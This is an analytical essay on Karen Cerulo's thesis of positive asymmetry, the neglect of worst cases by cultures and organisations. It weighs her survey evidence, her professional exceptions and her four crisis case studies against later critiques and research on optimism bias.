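# Karen Cerulo's positive asymmetry: why cultures and organisations neglect worst cases

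## The thesis of 2006: how a culture hides its worst cases

Positive asymmetry is the tendency to see the best outcomes of a situation in clear detail while the worst ones stay vague or out of sight. The American sociologist Karen Cerulo named the tendency in *Never Saw It Coming* (2006) and looked for its causes in society rather than in individual psychology. A worst case here is the most harmful outcome that a group recognises as possible in a situation, however improbable. Cerulo claims that people, especially Americans, are poor at describing worst cases, whether they are looking ahead or remembering, and that this is partly why families, workplaces and government agencies fail to prepare for them.

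Cerulo made her career at Rutgers University in New Jersey, where she studied how the symbols and categories a society shares affect what its members notice and remember, a field known as culture and cognition. The book began after an infection following surgery kept her out of work for a semester, as she recalled in Rutgers University's *Sociologist examines blind optimism in the age of the coronavirus*, an interview from 2020. She noticed that she had never thought she might become too ill to work; she had been "routinely sure everything would be okay". She then looked up polls on health, marriage and having children to find out whether other people were any better at picturing the worst.

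### From birds to outcomes

Cerulo starts from graded membership, the finding in cognitive science that people treat some members of a category as better examples of it than others. Everyone agrees that a penguin is a bird, but when people rate how good an example of a bird it is, on a scale from 1 to 7, they give it a lower mark than a robin or a sparrow. When they list as many birds as they can, they name robins earlier and more often than penguins. The psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975) set out this view as an alternative to an older one, in which a short set of features decides what belongs to a category, and whatever has those features belongs to it fully and equally. In the newer view, people compare the members of a category against its prototype, the idealised member at its centre.

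People grade members of a category by how closely they resemble its typical member. Suppose that people associate six features with birds: feathers, a beak, wings, flight, song and a small body. The robin has all six and the penguin has three, so the robin sits near the centre of the category and the penguin towards the edge. The category is least helpful for bringing to mind the members at its edge. Someone who hears that there is a bird in the yard will imagine something small and robin-like, and will need more detail before thinking of an ostrich.

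Cerulo extends the idea from kinds of thing to degrees of quality. She holds that people who judge a marriage, a job or an old age take the best case as their reference point and place other cases by their distance from it. Old age shows how this might work. Americans surveyed tend to expect to have enough money, stay in their own homes and remain mobile, which together form a detailed prototype. An old person who is short of money but otherwise well is still close to that prototype, while one who is poor, bedridden and in an institution shares almost nothing with it. People know this worst case mainly by what it lacks, so their picture of it has the least detail. The economist John Quiggin (2006), in *Draft Review of Cerulo*, summed up the result: people come to see best-case outcomes as more representative, or more normal, than worst-case ones.

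This extension is open to question because the word "best" changes its meaning. A robin is the best example of a bird in the sense that it is typical, not that it is the finest bird. If people graded old age the same way, their reference point would be an ordinary old age, with stiff joints and hospital visits, and a dreadful old age need be no further from it than a splendid one. Something has to shift the reference point from the usual to the ideal. In a review of *Never Saw It Coming*, the organisational theorist Karl Weick (2008) called Cerulo's move from individual grading to the thinking of whole cultures "a daring extrapolation", though he welcomed the book and credited her with adding a mechanism to the existing literature on worst cases.

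Cerulo argues that cultural practices turn the brain's general habit of treating categories unevenly into a more specific bias towards good outcomes. In an endorsement of her book, the sociologist Paul DiMaggio described the argument as having three layers: a habit of human cognition, cultural practices that reinforce it, and the rules and structures through which formal organisations make those practices permanent. A weakness in the cognitive layer is therefore less damaging than it looks, because the practices, if strong enough, could produce the bias even where ordinary categorising would not.

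### Eclipsing, clouding and recasting

Cerulo gives the practices three names in the book. Fourteen years later, in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, she described them in plainer words in the essay *No Time for Blind Optimism*.

Eclipsing removes the worst from view. In the essay's words, people "banish, seclude or shun" it. Cerulo's examples are prisoners, the sick and the mentally ill. Someone who has never visited a prison or sat with a dying relative has few details with which to imagine either.

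Clouding leaves the worst visible but indistinct, because so many images of the best surround it. Cerulo remarks in passing, without giving a count, that lists of the best outnumber lists of the worst twenty to one. Quiggin reports more substantial examples from the book that seem to be cases of clouding. Cerulo criticised baby-care manuals for giving too little space to developmental disorders, and for following what they did include with reassurances that serious problems are unlikely. She also argued that theology and art describe heaven in appealing detail and hell only in vague terms. Quiggin replied that a standard complaint about religious art is that hell and the devil are much more interesting than heaven, and he cited Dante and Milton. Dante describes hell in detail, with numbered circles and named inhabitants. Cerulo's example does not hold as a claim about theology and art in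 general, though a fourteenth-century poem is poor evidence of how Americans in 2006 pictured damnation.

Recasting redefines the worst so that it seems better than it is. The essay's example is the proverb about making lemonade from lemons. Cerulo gave a fuller example in the Rutgers University interview, when she predicted what would follow the pandemic. She said that once such an event is over, people suppress the really bad part and talk about how great they are for having come through it. Such stories keep the memory of the event but leave out the details that would help next time.

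All three practices affect expectations through memory. Cerulo writes that lessons stressing the positive give priority to sunny images in both individual and collective memory, and those images are then the easiest to recall when something new happens. In the bird experiments, too, the example nearest the centre comes to mind first. Here, though, people help create the centre, because they plan for what comes to mind, and the manuals, lists and stories they produce supply the next person with more good cases. Cerulo allows that definitions of best and worst vary with time and place, but she holds that the preference for the best is fairly constant.

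### The stigma on pessimists

Describing the worst aloud could interrupt this cycle, but Cerulo argues that the culture penalises people who do so. She said in the interview that children learn early to be optimistic, and also learn that negative thinking carries a stigma: "No one wants to be called a downer."

*Dear Oprah*, a 2007 open letter in Slate in which the journalist John Gravois urged the television host Oprah Winfrey to interview Cerulo, lists words for people who dwell on the worst: doomsayer, alarmist, naysayer, defeatist and killjoy. Gravois found it hard to think of a word that praises contemplating the worst. English does have a few, such as "prudent" and "far-sighted", and it has "Pollyanna" as an insult for excessive optimists. But the compliments mostly go to people who prepare quietly, for instance by buying insurance, while people who talk about the house burning down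 get the insults. That difference is enough to support Cerulo's thesis, which is about how well a group can describe the worst, because somebody has to speak to describe it.

Incentives make the effect worse. A person who voices the worst case loses reputation immediately, while any benefit comes later and goes to the whole group. If the warning prevents the disaster, the speaker looks like an alarmist. People who see the danger clearly therefore have a reason to keep quiet, and their colleagues get no practice in thinking about it.

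### Optimism bias and the normalisation of deviance

Two better-known ideas overlap with positive asymmetry. One is optimism bias, an individual's tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Optimism bias is an error about probability, whereas positive asymmetry concerns how much detail people picture when they imagine an outcome. An engaged couple may know the divorce rate and assume it applies to them, yet have little idea what a separation would involve, such as who would keep the flat or where the children would sleep.

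The remedies differ too. As Quiggin notes, Cerulo attributes failures of preparation to cultural norms rather than incompetent individuals, so a course in probability would not address the cause. But her evidence does not always keep to the distinction. A poll in which most respondents are sure they will stay married for life measures their expectations, which relate to optimism bias, but does not directly measure how vividly they can imagine a divorce.

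The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her work on NASA and the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, to describe how a group comes to accept warning signs as normal. Engineers had seen damage to the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The people in Vaughan's account saw the danger, measured it and discussed it. In Cerulo's account the trouble starts earlier, because the group never forms a definite picture of the disaster that would help it interpret a warning.

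Choo (2008) argues in *Organizational Disasters* that organisations filter out warning signals or fail to recognise them before a disaster because of epistemic blind spots, risk denial and structural impediments. Of these, positive asymmetry is closest to a blind spot, and the normalisation of deviance to a form of denial that grows with experience. They can occur together, and recasting looks much like what Vaughan described, but an organisation's records should distinguish them. Minutes support Vaughan's explanation if they show a group tolerating a known fault a little more each time, and Cerulo's if nobody ever spells out what the fault could lead to.

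### Clarke's *Worst Cases*

Another Rutgers sociologist, Lee Clarke, published *Worst Cases* (2005) with the same press a year before Cerulo's book. Clarke argues that disasters are a normal part of life, and that modern societies make more and graver ones possible by concentrating people and making them depend on one another. Clarke also argues against probabilism, the view that likelihood is the only rational guide to a decision. University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke* uses the example of flying. Passengers know that a crash is extremely unlikely, but they also know what follows if an aircraft gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet, and Clarke thinks it reasonable to worry about both. Clarke calls thinking about consequences, whatever their odds, possibilistic thinking, and intends it to balance the calculation of odds without replacing it.

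Clarke argues that people ought to think about worst cases, and Cerulo explains why they find it difficult. Both think that what counts as a worst case depends on culture, but they disagree about how visible worst cases are. Clarke holds that they are so common in everyday life that they have become mundane, while Cerulo's 2020 essay calls them invisible to most people. Both could be right if the films and news reports that Americans watch are full of asteroids and terrorists, but hardly anyone can describe what their own bankruptcy would be like. The asymmetry would then apply mainly to outcomes that people might have to act on themselves, which is a narrower claim than Cerulo's.

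Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, is a harder case for Cerulo's thesis. Clarke points out that the disaster was "predictable and predicted". Engineers knew how to keep the water out, and disaster researchers could already say how many residents would not leave and what help they would need. The city flooded even though experts had foreseen the worst case in detail. Clarke blames officials' incompetence as well as their failure of imagination, and treats power as a central part of any disaster. Cerulo can reply that the people who foresaw the worst were not the ones who needed to act on it, and that organisations determine whether such knowledge reaches the right people. This is plausible, but it shifts much of the explanation from culture in general to the structure of particular organisations.

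### What would count for and against the thesis

If Cerulo is right, people who describe the best and worst versions of the same thing, such as a retirement or a product launch, should describe the best more readily and in more detail. This gap should be widest where eclipsing, clouding and recasting are strongest, and it should shrink or reverse in groups whose rules require them to define failure exactly. Cerulo found this reversal, called negative asymmetry, among medical workers and computer technicians, who define the worst case precisely and leave the normal one vague. After a disaster, the gap should narrow for a while and then widen again as people recast what happened.

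If the gap were the same size in every society and profession, that would count heavily against Cerulo's thesis, because a universal habit of mind could explain it without cultural practices. Comparing countries matters for the same reason. Cerulo singles out American and Western European cultures, and a study of Americans alone cannot show that they differ from anyone else. It would be just as damaging to the thesis if groups with a detailed picture of the worst prepared no better than groups without one.

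The thesis is harder to test when it becomes a judgement about how much attention worst cases deserve. Quiggin felt that Cerulo left writers of baby-care manuals with no good option. She faults them for hiding the worst if they play down the risks, but if they emphasise the risks, more expectant parents may choose amniocentesis, a prenatal test whose own risks, as she points out, often outweigh its benefits. He also objected that she offers no framework for decisions about improbable extremes and ignores the large literature on risk analysis. His own sketch of a framework first sets aside dangers too improbable to deserve further attention, such as shark attacks, and those that nobody could reduce at the time of his review, such as a massive asteroid impact. For the rest, people should weigh the burden of each precaution against the harm it prevents. By that standard, some neglect of worst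 cases is sensible, so vagueness about a worst case is not necessarily a mistake.

The same difficulty affects Cerulo's claim that deviant groups receive the opposite treatment, with undue attention to their worst features. One of her examples is the press coverage of Heaven's Gate, a cult whose members believed that a spaceship following the comet Hale-Bopp would take them from Earth. Quiggin observes that all thirty-nine members died in a mass suicide, which the book mentions only in an endnote. Whether the coverage was unduly negative depends on how bad the facts were. A fair test of positive asymmetry would require researchers to state what an adequate description of the worst case should contain before they examine how a group described it.

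## The evidence in the book: surveys, two professions and four crises

Cerulo draws on interviews, surveys, fiction, press reports and official records. The surveys support her claim that positive asymmetry is widespread. The example of two professions whose members focus on worst cases supports her claim that a culture can undo it. Her comparison of four crises links an organisation's structure to how well it copes with disaster.

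### Confident couples and comfortable retirements

The clearest figures concern marriage. Cerulo told Rutgers University that 40 to 50 percent of married couples divorce, although 80 to 90 percent of poll respondents are sure that they will be married for life. At the midpoints of these ranges, 85 people in every 100 are sure and 45 in every 100 will divorce. Even if all 15 unsure people divorce, at least 30 of the 85 who were sure must divorce too. That minimum is 20 at the low end of both ranges and 40 at the high end.

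The calculation holds only if the people in the polls face the divorce rate that Cerulo quotes. That rate covers the whole course of a marriage, and someone who has been happily married for thirty years has good reason to feel sure the marriage will last. Baker and Emery (1993), in *When Every Relationship Is Above Average*, avoided this problem by surveying people at the start of a first marriage. They wrote to recent applicants for marriage licences in a Virginia city, and 137 people replied, about half of those eligible. Most had been married for less than two months. Their median estimate of the share of American couples who would eventually divorce was 50 percent, which was correct. Their median estimate of their own chance of divorce was 0. If half of the group put their risk at zero, the group's average could match the 50 percent rate only if the other half put theirs close to 100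 percent, which newlyweds are unlikely to do.

Baker and Emery also asked respondents to suppose that they did divorce, which comes closer to Cerulo's question of how people picture the worst. The median respondent thought that 40 percent of parents awarded child support receive all of it, but 98 percent expected their own spouse to pay in full. More than 95 percent of the women expected to get primary custody of any children, as did more than 40 percent of the men. This supports Cerulo in part, since respondents imagined their own divorce going much better than they thought divorces generally do. But their picture of divorce in general was fairly accurate, and they could describe the worst case when it happened to other people.

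Baker and Emery gave the same questionnaire to 92 law students before a course in family law and to 80 at the end. The median score on 50 questions about divorce law rose from 32 to 35, but the students' expectations about their own marriages did not change significantly. Cerulo's explanation, based on cultural norms, would predict this, but Baker and Emery attributed it to cognitive biases. We cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

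Other newlyweds have given less confident answers. Campbell (2008) found that 72 percent of the newlyweds in a doctoral study indicated some expectation of divorce, and that about half expected to experience infidelity. A person who sees only a small chance of divorce could count as having "some expectation" of it and might still tell a pollster that the marriage will last. Even so, Campbell's divorce figure is hard to reconcile with a median of zero, and it suggests that the answers depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

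The figures on old age are too inexact to repeat the calculation that works for marriage. Cerulo cites polls by AARP, the American association for older people, in which "large percentages" of respondents were certain they would keep their money, homes and mobility. Most had no plan for old age. According to Gravois's letter in Slate, the researcher who wrote the AARP study thought that elderly Americans had a "high probability" of falling into poverty at some point, and that the respondents had unrealistic expectations about their physical abilities.

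Gravois also reports that only 30 percent of Americans had written a will, a third of sunbathers used sunscreen, and Californians were almost twice as likely to play the lottery as to buy earthquake insurance. These statistics are weaker evidence because they record what people do rather than what they imagine. Lottery tickets are cheap and earthquake insurance is expensive, so a Californian who vividly imagines their house collapsing might still buy only the ticket.

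### Can unbiased people look optimistic?

People's expectations can differ from what happens to them without anyone being biased. If 100 couples each have a 55 percent chance of staying together, and know it, all of them can reasonably tell a pollster that they expect to stay married, though about 45 will turn out to be wrong. This objection applies to the marriage polls unless respondents meant the word "sure" literally. It doesn't apply to Baker and Emery's study, because they asked respondents for a likelihood.

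Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, raised a more technical doubt about research on optimism bias. Much of that research asks people how likely they are to experience an event, such as getting heart disease, compared with the average person of their age and sex. They answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Individual risks should average out to the average risk, so researchers have taken a group mean below zero as a sign of optimism. Harris and Hahn showed that unbiased people can also produce a mean below zero.

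Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate this with lung cancer, which about 6 percent of people in the United Kingdom develop. Suppose everybody knows their own future. The 6 percent who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94 percent know their risk is zero, which is only a little below the average of 6 percent, so they circle −1. The mean is 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76, which looks like optimism although every answer is well informed. For the mean to reach zero, the future patients would have to circle nearly +16, but the scale stops at +3. Small samples add to the effect, because they are more likely to contain too few members of a minority than too many. If a sample of 100 includes five future patients instead of six, the mean falls to −0.80.

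The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about rare good events, whereas true optimists should look optimistic about them. Harris and colleagues used this difference and other controls in five studies and found no remaining optimism. In two of the studies, participants even overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

Little of this applies to the marriage figures. The artefact needs a comparative scale and is strongest for rare events, whereas Cerulo compares people's confidence with an actual divorce rate of nearly one in two. If everybody knew their own future, 55 people in 100 would be sure of staying married, rather than 85. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, a review of three decades of research, defends the whole field on similar grounds. It separates four ways of measuring unrealistic optimism and concludes that the criticisms mainly affect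 one, in which researchers compare a group's ratings of its own risk with its ratings of the average person's.

A stricter method is to compare each person's forecast with what later happened to them, as Dawson (2023) did in *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*. Each year, 36,312 people in the United Kingdom said whether they expected to be financially better off, worse off or about the same a year later. Dawson counted a year as better or worse if household income, adjusted for prices and household size, changed by more than 5 percent. Forecasts were too optimistic in 35.0 percent of cases and too pessimistic in 33.8 percent, a statistically significant but very small difference. People mostly went wrong by expecting nothing to change. They predicted a worse year 16 percent of the time and a better one 22 percent of the time, but had a worse year 37 percent of the time and a better one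 40 percent.

That pattern fits a reference point at the ordinary case better than one at the best case, and putting it at the best case was the doubtful step in Cerulo's extension of graded membership. The test is not decisive, because respondents may have called a 6 percent change "about the same", a year is a short horizon, and a dip in income is far from a worst case.

Researchers still disagree about whether individuals are biased against bad news. In a common experiment, people estimate their own chance of some event, learn how often it really happens and then estimate again. They tend to adjust more after good news than after bad. Burton and colleagues reported in 2022 that a similar imbalance appears with neutral events, which would suggest that the method creates it. Garrett and Sharot repeated the experiment with 100 people, using events such as buying laundry detergent, and found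 no such imbalance (*There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, 2023). If they are right, people do resist bad news in particular, which would help to explain why optimism survives experience. Cerulo would still have to show what culture adds to this individual bias.

### Medical workers and computer technicians

Cerulo's best evidence for the role of culture comes from the medical workers and computer technicians who show negative asymmetry. As Gravois describes it in Slate, they begin a case by assuming the worst, then consider less serious possibilities. Their protocols require exact definitions of the most severe illnesses and malfunctions, which they revise as they learn more, but their definitions of health and normal function are looser. A technician reporting a fault has to state what failed, when and on which machine, but can describe a working machine as "working normally".

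If members of the same society can learn to think this way, positive asymmetry is not a fixed property of the human mind. Cerulo therefore asks what frees these groups from it. *Positive group think hurts decision-making*, a reader's summary of the book (mrzepczynski, 2010), lists four conditions: formal knowledge, high individuality, a service orientation and open boundaries. Three of them reappear, as autonomy, service and porous boundaries, in Cerulo's own 2020 account of organisations that handle disasters well.

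These conditions might make it easier to recognise and report problems. Formal knowledge gives people terms for describing failure, so naming a fault is seen as competence rather than pessimism. People with some autonomy can report a problem without asking permission. A service orientation ties their success to the patient or the user, who gains nothing from reassurance if the diagnosis is wrong. Open boundaries allow them to hear about failures elsewhere.

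A simpler explanation, however, is exposure to failure. Doctors mostly see people who are ill, and technicians get calls about machines that have stopped working. Failure is the typical case in their work, and on the ordinary account of graded membership, people picture the typical case in most detail. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need an occupation that deals with failure all day but lacks the four conditions, such as claims clerks who follow a script. If the clerks also defined failure precisely and normality vaguely, exposure would be enough to explain the pattern. But Quiggin describes the medical group as public health professionals, who watch over populations that are mostly well, and exposure explains their outlook less easily than a surgeon's.

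### Webs and hierarchies in four crises

In the final part of the argument, Cerulo moves from professions to organisations. Cerulo defines a weblike organisation as one with global, regional, national and local bases. Its centre sees its mission as service and coordination, the other parts have some autonomy, and information crosses the boundaries between them in many directions. In an M-form organisation, power runs from the top down. The centre limits the autonomy of the other parts, boundaries are rigid, and the people giving orders often ignore reports from those on the ground. The term can be confusing because in business history an M-form company is one whose divisions largely run themselves.

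Cerulo compares two crises that hierarchies handled with two that webs handled, and concludes that the webs were much better at limiting the damage.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is her first hierarchical case. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, advised against flying because they feared that the cold would stop the rubber seals from working. *The Technology Almost Always Fails Last*, by tyweeks, describes how managers questioned the engineers' certainty and called their data inconclusive. A senior executive told one engineer to put on his management hat, and Thiokol reversed its recommendation. NASA's top decision-makers never heard the original advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

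Gravois, summarising the book, blames NASA's preoccupation with a perfect launch. That may be true of the people at the top, but the engineers foresaw a specific worst case and warned of it. The case is therefore better evidence about how a warning moves through an organisation than about a shared inability to imagine disaster.

In the summer of 2001 the FBI's Phoenix office sent a memo suggesting that al-Qaida was using flight schools to infiltrate civil aviation. Headquarters did not act on it before the September 11 attacks. A lecture slide, Cal State Long Beach's *Disaster by Management*, attributes the failure partly to structure. Intelligence and criminal investigation had separate chains of command with a firewall between them, and senior managers did not pass what they knew about risks down to the analysts, who lacked the context to interpret reports from the field. This part of the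 account fits Cerulo's description of an M-form organisation well.

The slide also gives a cause that has little to do with shape. Internal investigations into racial profiling and abuses of foreign intelligence surveillance law had encouraged junior analysts to ignore warnings from field offices. Those analysts may have had a clear worst case in mind, an inquiry into their own conduct. The attack itself had also been described in advance. A commenter on Quiggin's review quotes a CBS News article about a report prepared for US intelligence in September 1999, which said that al-Qaida suicide bombers could crash an aircraft full of explosives into the Pentagon or the White House. Another commenter replied that "could" is not "would", and before the attack the memo, too, described one possibility among many.

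SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, emerged in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. Local doctors saw the first cases, but the Chinese authorities did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. Cerulo told Rutgers University that from then on the WHO acted as a web, with a centre that organised and enabled others without necessarily giving them orders. Van Baalen and Van Fenema (2009) studied the roles of Canada, China and the WHO, and also treat the response as a network. They give the central role to information, which participants shared across the world at once and used to adjust their actions. By Cerulo's figures, 8,098 people caught the disease and 774 died before the epidemic ended.

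Y2K, the other weblike case, was a fault in computer programs that stored years as two digits and might therefore read 2000 as 1900. Programmers warned of the problem years ahead, and American companies and public agencies spent heavily on finding and correcting the faulty code. The new year began without serious disruption, which Cerulo credits to the preparation.

### How much four cases can show

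Two of the four crises ended well, and both involved weblike structures. If structure made no difference and the two "weblike" labels were assigned at random, they would match both successes one time in six. That is weak evidence even from a random sample, and Cerulo knew how each crisis had ended when she chose and classified it. Her comparison includes no web that failed and no hierarchy that succeeded, although NASA could have provided an example of a successful hierarchy. Every crew had come home from the twenty-four shuttle missions before Challenger's last. Some of those flights were lucky, as the damaged seals showed, but a structure that stayed much the same cannot by itself explain why one launch ended in disaster.

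The organisations also faced different tasks. SARS was already killing people by the time the WHO became involved, so nobody had to imagine it, while NASA and the FBI had to act on a danger that had not yet materialised. Thiokol's engineers had one evening to make their case, but the programmers had years and knew the exact deadline. The nature of the threat also mattered. SARS patients were most infectious once they were visibly ill, so isolating the sick could stop the disease, whereas al-Qaida was hiding its plans.

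The effects of profession and structure are also hard to separate, because the two successes were a medical crisis and a computing crisis, and Cerulo had already identified those two professions as exceptions. Gravois credits the professions with averting both disasters, while Cerulo's 2020 essay credits the webs. Only Challenger helps to separate the two explanations, because a group of specialists with a precise idea of failure worked within a hierarchy and lost the argument. This suggests that expertise is not enough when managers can overrule it, though it is a single case.

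Quiggin objects that Cerulo accepts, almost without criticism, the official view that Y2K was a disaster averted. Russia and Italy did little to prepare and came through fine, even though Australia had reduced its Moscow embassy to a skeleton staff and the American and British authorities had issued travel warnings for Italy. Quiggin had argued in the *Australian Financial Review* in September 1999 that the best policy for nearly everybody, apart from operators of nuclear reactors and the like, was to "fix on failure", meaning to wait and repair whatever broke. His evidence was that the 2000 financial year had already begun without serious incidents.

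He also criticises Cerulo's reliance on Peter de Jager, a prominent Y2K campaigner who warned that chips in cars, lifts and aircraft would fail. Quiggin says those chips neither kept nor needed a calendar date. On this view, Y2K campaigners pictured in detail a worst case that was largely imaginary, a danger of negative asymmetry that Cerulo's comparison leaves out.

It remains uncertain how much harm the Y2K work prevented. Quiggin's comparison doesn't settle the question, because Russia depended less on computers than the United States did, and countries that did little may have benefited from software that American suppliers had already corrected. Without Y2K, the case for webs rests on one success and two failures.

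Some support comes from outside the book. Kelly and Stark interviewed executives and employees of financial firms that had offices in or beside the World Trade Center, and found that strong personal ties, self-organisation among colleagues and nonhierarchical relations had helped the firms recover after September 11. They studied firms that did recover, and they looked at what people did after the attacks, so their findings are more about response than foresight. This looser way of working may also have been hard to sustain. One person said of the achievements of the first two weeks, "I just wish we could repeat it going forward."

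## Objections and later tests, 2007 to 2025

Sociologists received the book warmly. In *Contemporary Sociology*, Robert Zussman called it "a work of disciplined imagination at its best" and a model for thinking about culture, cognition and social structure together. The publisher chose those lines to advertise the book, so they don't show any doubts he had. Amy Ansell reviewed it in *Social Forces* in June 2009. In the *American Journal of Sociology*, Weick credited Cerulo with three new contributions: the mechanism, a wider range of settings than earlier writers had covered, and an insistence that the unique details of a worst case are what matter. He described her work on groups that accept negative asymmetry as "initial efforts".

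Weick's lesson differs slightly from Cerulo's. He wrote that readers come away with a new appreciation of mindful attention, resilient action and improvisation. Attention may help people to see a disaster coming, but resilience and improvisation are most useful when nobody has foreseen it. An organisation that is good at both can survive some disasters it failed to foresee, which makes positive asymmetry less dangerous than Cerulo suggests.

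The journalist Barbara Ehrenreich brought the thesis to a wider public in *Bright-sided* (2009), an attack on the American positive-thinking movement. She called Cerulo's book "remarkable" and extended its argument, claiming that positive thinking led officials to overlook clues before September 11 and overestimate the strength of the New Orleans levees, and enabled businesses to make the unsafe loans behind the financial crisis. A reviewer in The Christian Century joked about how much she blamed on positive thinking, adding the decline of network television and the Chicago Cubs' century without a World Series title to the list.

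Almost any disaster looks afterwards like a failure to imagine the worst, so a writer who starts from disasters will find optimism behind almost all of them. The mortgage loans also have a simpler explanation. A lender who sells a mortgage to somebody else loses little if the borrower defaults, and so may make the loan even when expecting a default.

### Is bad stronger than good?

Psychologists have much evidence that seems to contradict Cerulo. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed research on everyday events, traumas, close relationships, social networks and learning, and found that bad events have more power than good ones in all of these areas. Bad feedback has more impact than good feedback. People process bad information more thoroughly than good information, and they form bad impressions and stereotypes faster and give them up less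 readily. Baumeister and colleagues found "hardly any exceptions". Years later, one of them said in the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things* that several researchers had told him they wanted to find an exception, but that none had materialised.

Bad things hold people's attention well, yet people are poor at picturing them. One way to reconcile these findings is to separate reacting to a harm from imagining one. A harsh review at work contains the details, so the person who receives it doesn't need to supply them. To imagine losing the job next year, that person has to find the details in memory or in stories about other people, and Cerulo thinks culture restricts both. The same person could brood over the review for a week and still have no idea what a year of unemployment would be like.

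The power of bad things may help explain why people avoid thinking about them. If imagining a parent's death hurts more than imagining a parent's ninetieth birthday pleases, people will spend more time thinking about the birthday and know it in more detail. Eclipsing and clouding would then be ways a group spares its members unpleasant thoughts. Stereotypes fit this account too, since a negative stereotype of prisoners can be strong and hard to dislodge while containing almost no information about prison.

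This reconciliation does not cover Cerulo's claim that people describe the best moments of their lives better than the worst. The worst moments have already happened, so their details are known. If people process bad events more thoroughly, they should remember them in more detail than good ones. Cerulo can answer that these memories lose detail as people recast them in retelling. A researcher could test this by asking the same people to describe a good and a bad experience at intervals, and counting the details each time.

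The reconciliation also predicts that people who have to invent a worst case will describe it in little detail, while people who read a detailed one will react to it more strongly than to an equally detailed best case.

### Vivid worst cases and neglected odds

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) that people and governments ignore some worst cases altogether and overreact to others. His main contrast is between terrorism, which Americans feared intensely after September 11, and climate change, which worried them much less. He attributes the overreaction partly to what he calls probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is.

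An experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, which Sunstein has cited, shows the effect. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing 20 dollars. The median answer was 1 dollar when the chance was 1 percent and 18 dollars when it was 99 percent. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the same increase in probability raised the median by less than half, from 7 dollars to 10 dollars.

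Ashley Fox, a scholar of health policy who applied these ideas to COVID-19 in May 2020, uses "probability neglect" for both too much fear of a risk and too little, and links it to Sunstein's broader term "misfearing". Whether the term is used her way or Sunstein's, his account challenges the idea that Americans have a general bias towards the best case, because a culture that hid all its worst cases could not have reacted to September 11 as America did. Cerulo's thesis can still hold if vivid worst cases are the exception, and if most of them become vivid only after something similar has happened. That is plausible for terrorism, and it fits her claim that people imagine what they can draw from memory.

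The objection does more damage to her remedy. If picturing the worst more clearly makes people ignore the odds, they may spend heavily on remote dangers, as Quiggin thought they had done over Y2K. A good description of a worst case can guard against this by setting out everything that would have to go wrong first. But detail also makes a story more convincing, so the same description might persuade one reader that the disaster is remote and another that it is likely. Cerulo's technicians avoid the problem because they can test a suspected fault within the hour, but people who imagine a war or a pandemic have no such check.

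### Conspiracy thinking

In *Collisions Between Institutional and Populist Risk Imaginaries* (2019), Ryan Hagen finds a danger in Cerulo's concept of negative asymmetry, the habit of mind that puts the worst case in the foreground. Hagen wanted to explain why people resist policies meant to protect them from disasters and epidemics. Some of that resistance consists of conspiracy theories in which the main source of risk is a secret agenda among the institutions and experts who say they are acting in the public interest. Hagen argues that such theories grow out of negative asymmetry, which service-oriented professionals also use to sharpen their foresight, and he calls conspiracy thinking its "dark side".

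The Social Science Research Council cites Cerulo in a discussion of conspiracy theories after disasters, and gives the example of Hurricane Helene, which struck the United States in 2024. False stories about the government's response spread so widely that the Federal Emergency Management Agency published a fact-checking website. The people who spread these stories readily imagined the worst of the agency, and the stories hindered relief work.

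Hagen's essay is theoretical and does not test whether conspiracy theorists describe worst cases in more detail than other people. Many of their stories seem vague about details a technician would want, such as who did what and when. But if Hagen is even partly right, negative asymmetry alone does not explain why doctors and technicians prepare well. These professionals also revise their definitions as new cases come in, whereas a believer in a cover-up can treat missing evidence as further proof. Of the conditions that Cerulo thinks free professionals from positive asymmetry, formal knowledge and open boundaries look the most important here, because they expose a suspected worst case to correction.

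### Climate change: named often, studied little

Without drawing on Cerulo, Joe Davidson and Luke Kemp argue for picturing the worst in *Climate catastrophe* (2023). They distinguish climate doomists, who think catastrophe is imminent and unavoidable, from climate risk realists, who think it is one possible future that people should assess and guard against. Critics tend to group the two together. Davidson and Kemp defend the realists, and argue that fatalism comes from messages that call disaster inevitable rather than from discussion of extreme risks as such. They cite a 2015 meta-analysis, which concluded that fear-based messages change intentions, attitudes and behaviour under most circumstances, and found none in which they backfired. An earlier meta-analysis was less favourable to such messages.

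Worst cases are visible in talk about the climate. American news outlets used the phrase "climate catastrophe" twice as often in 2021 as in 2020, and British ones three times as often. Yet in *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called the possibility of worldwide collapse or extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". A society can evidently mention a worst case often and still know little about how it would unfold. This is positive asymmetry on Cerulo's definition, which concerns how much detail people have, but it does not fit her statement that worst cases are invisible to most people.

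The second piece of evidence comes from the models economists use to estimate future climate damage, which link the climate to the economy. The most influential is William Nordhaus's Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model. Davidson and Kemp point out that it cannot produce a permanent economic collapse. Its equations assume that labour productivity keeps growing and that everyone who wants work has it, so the workforce stays productive even during a social breakdown. Even pessimists who rely on the model will never see the worst case among its results. Cerulo devoted a chapter of her book to positive asymmetry in scientific measurement, and this looks like a strong example of it.

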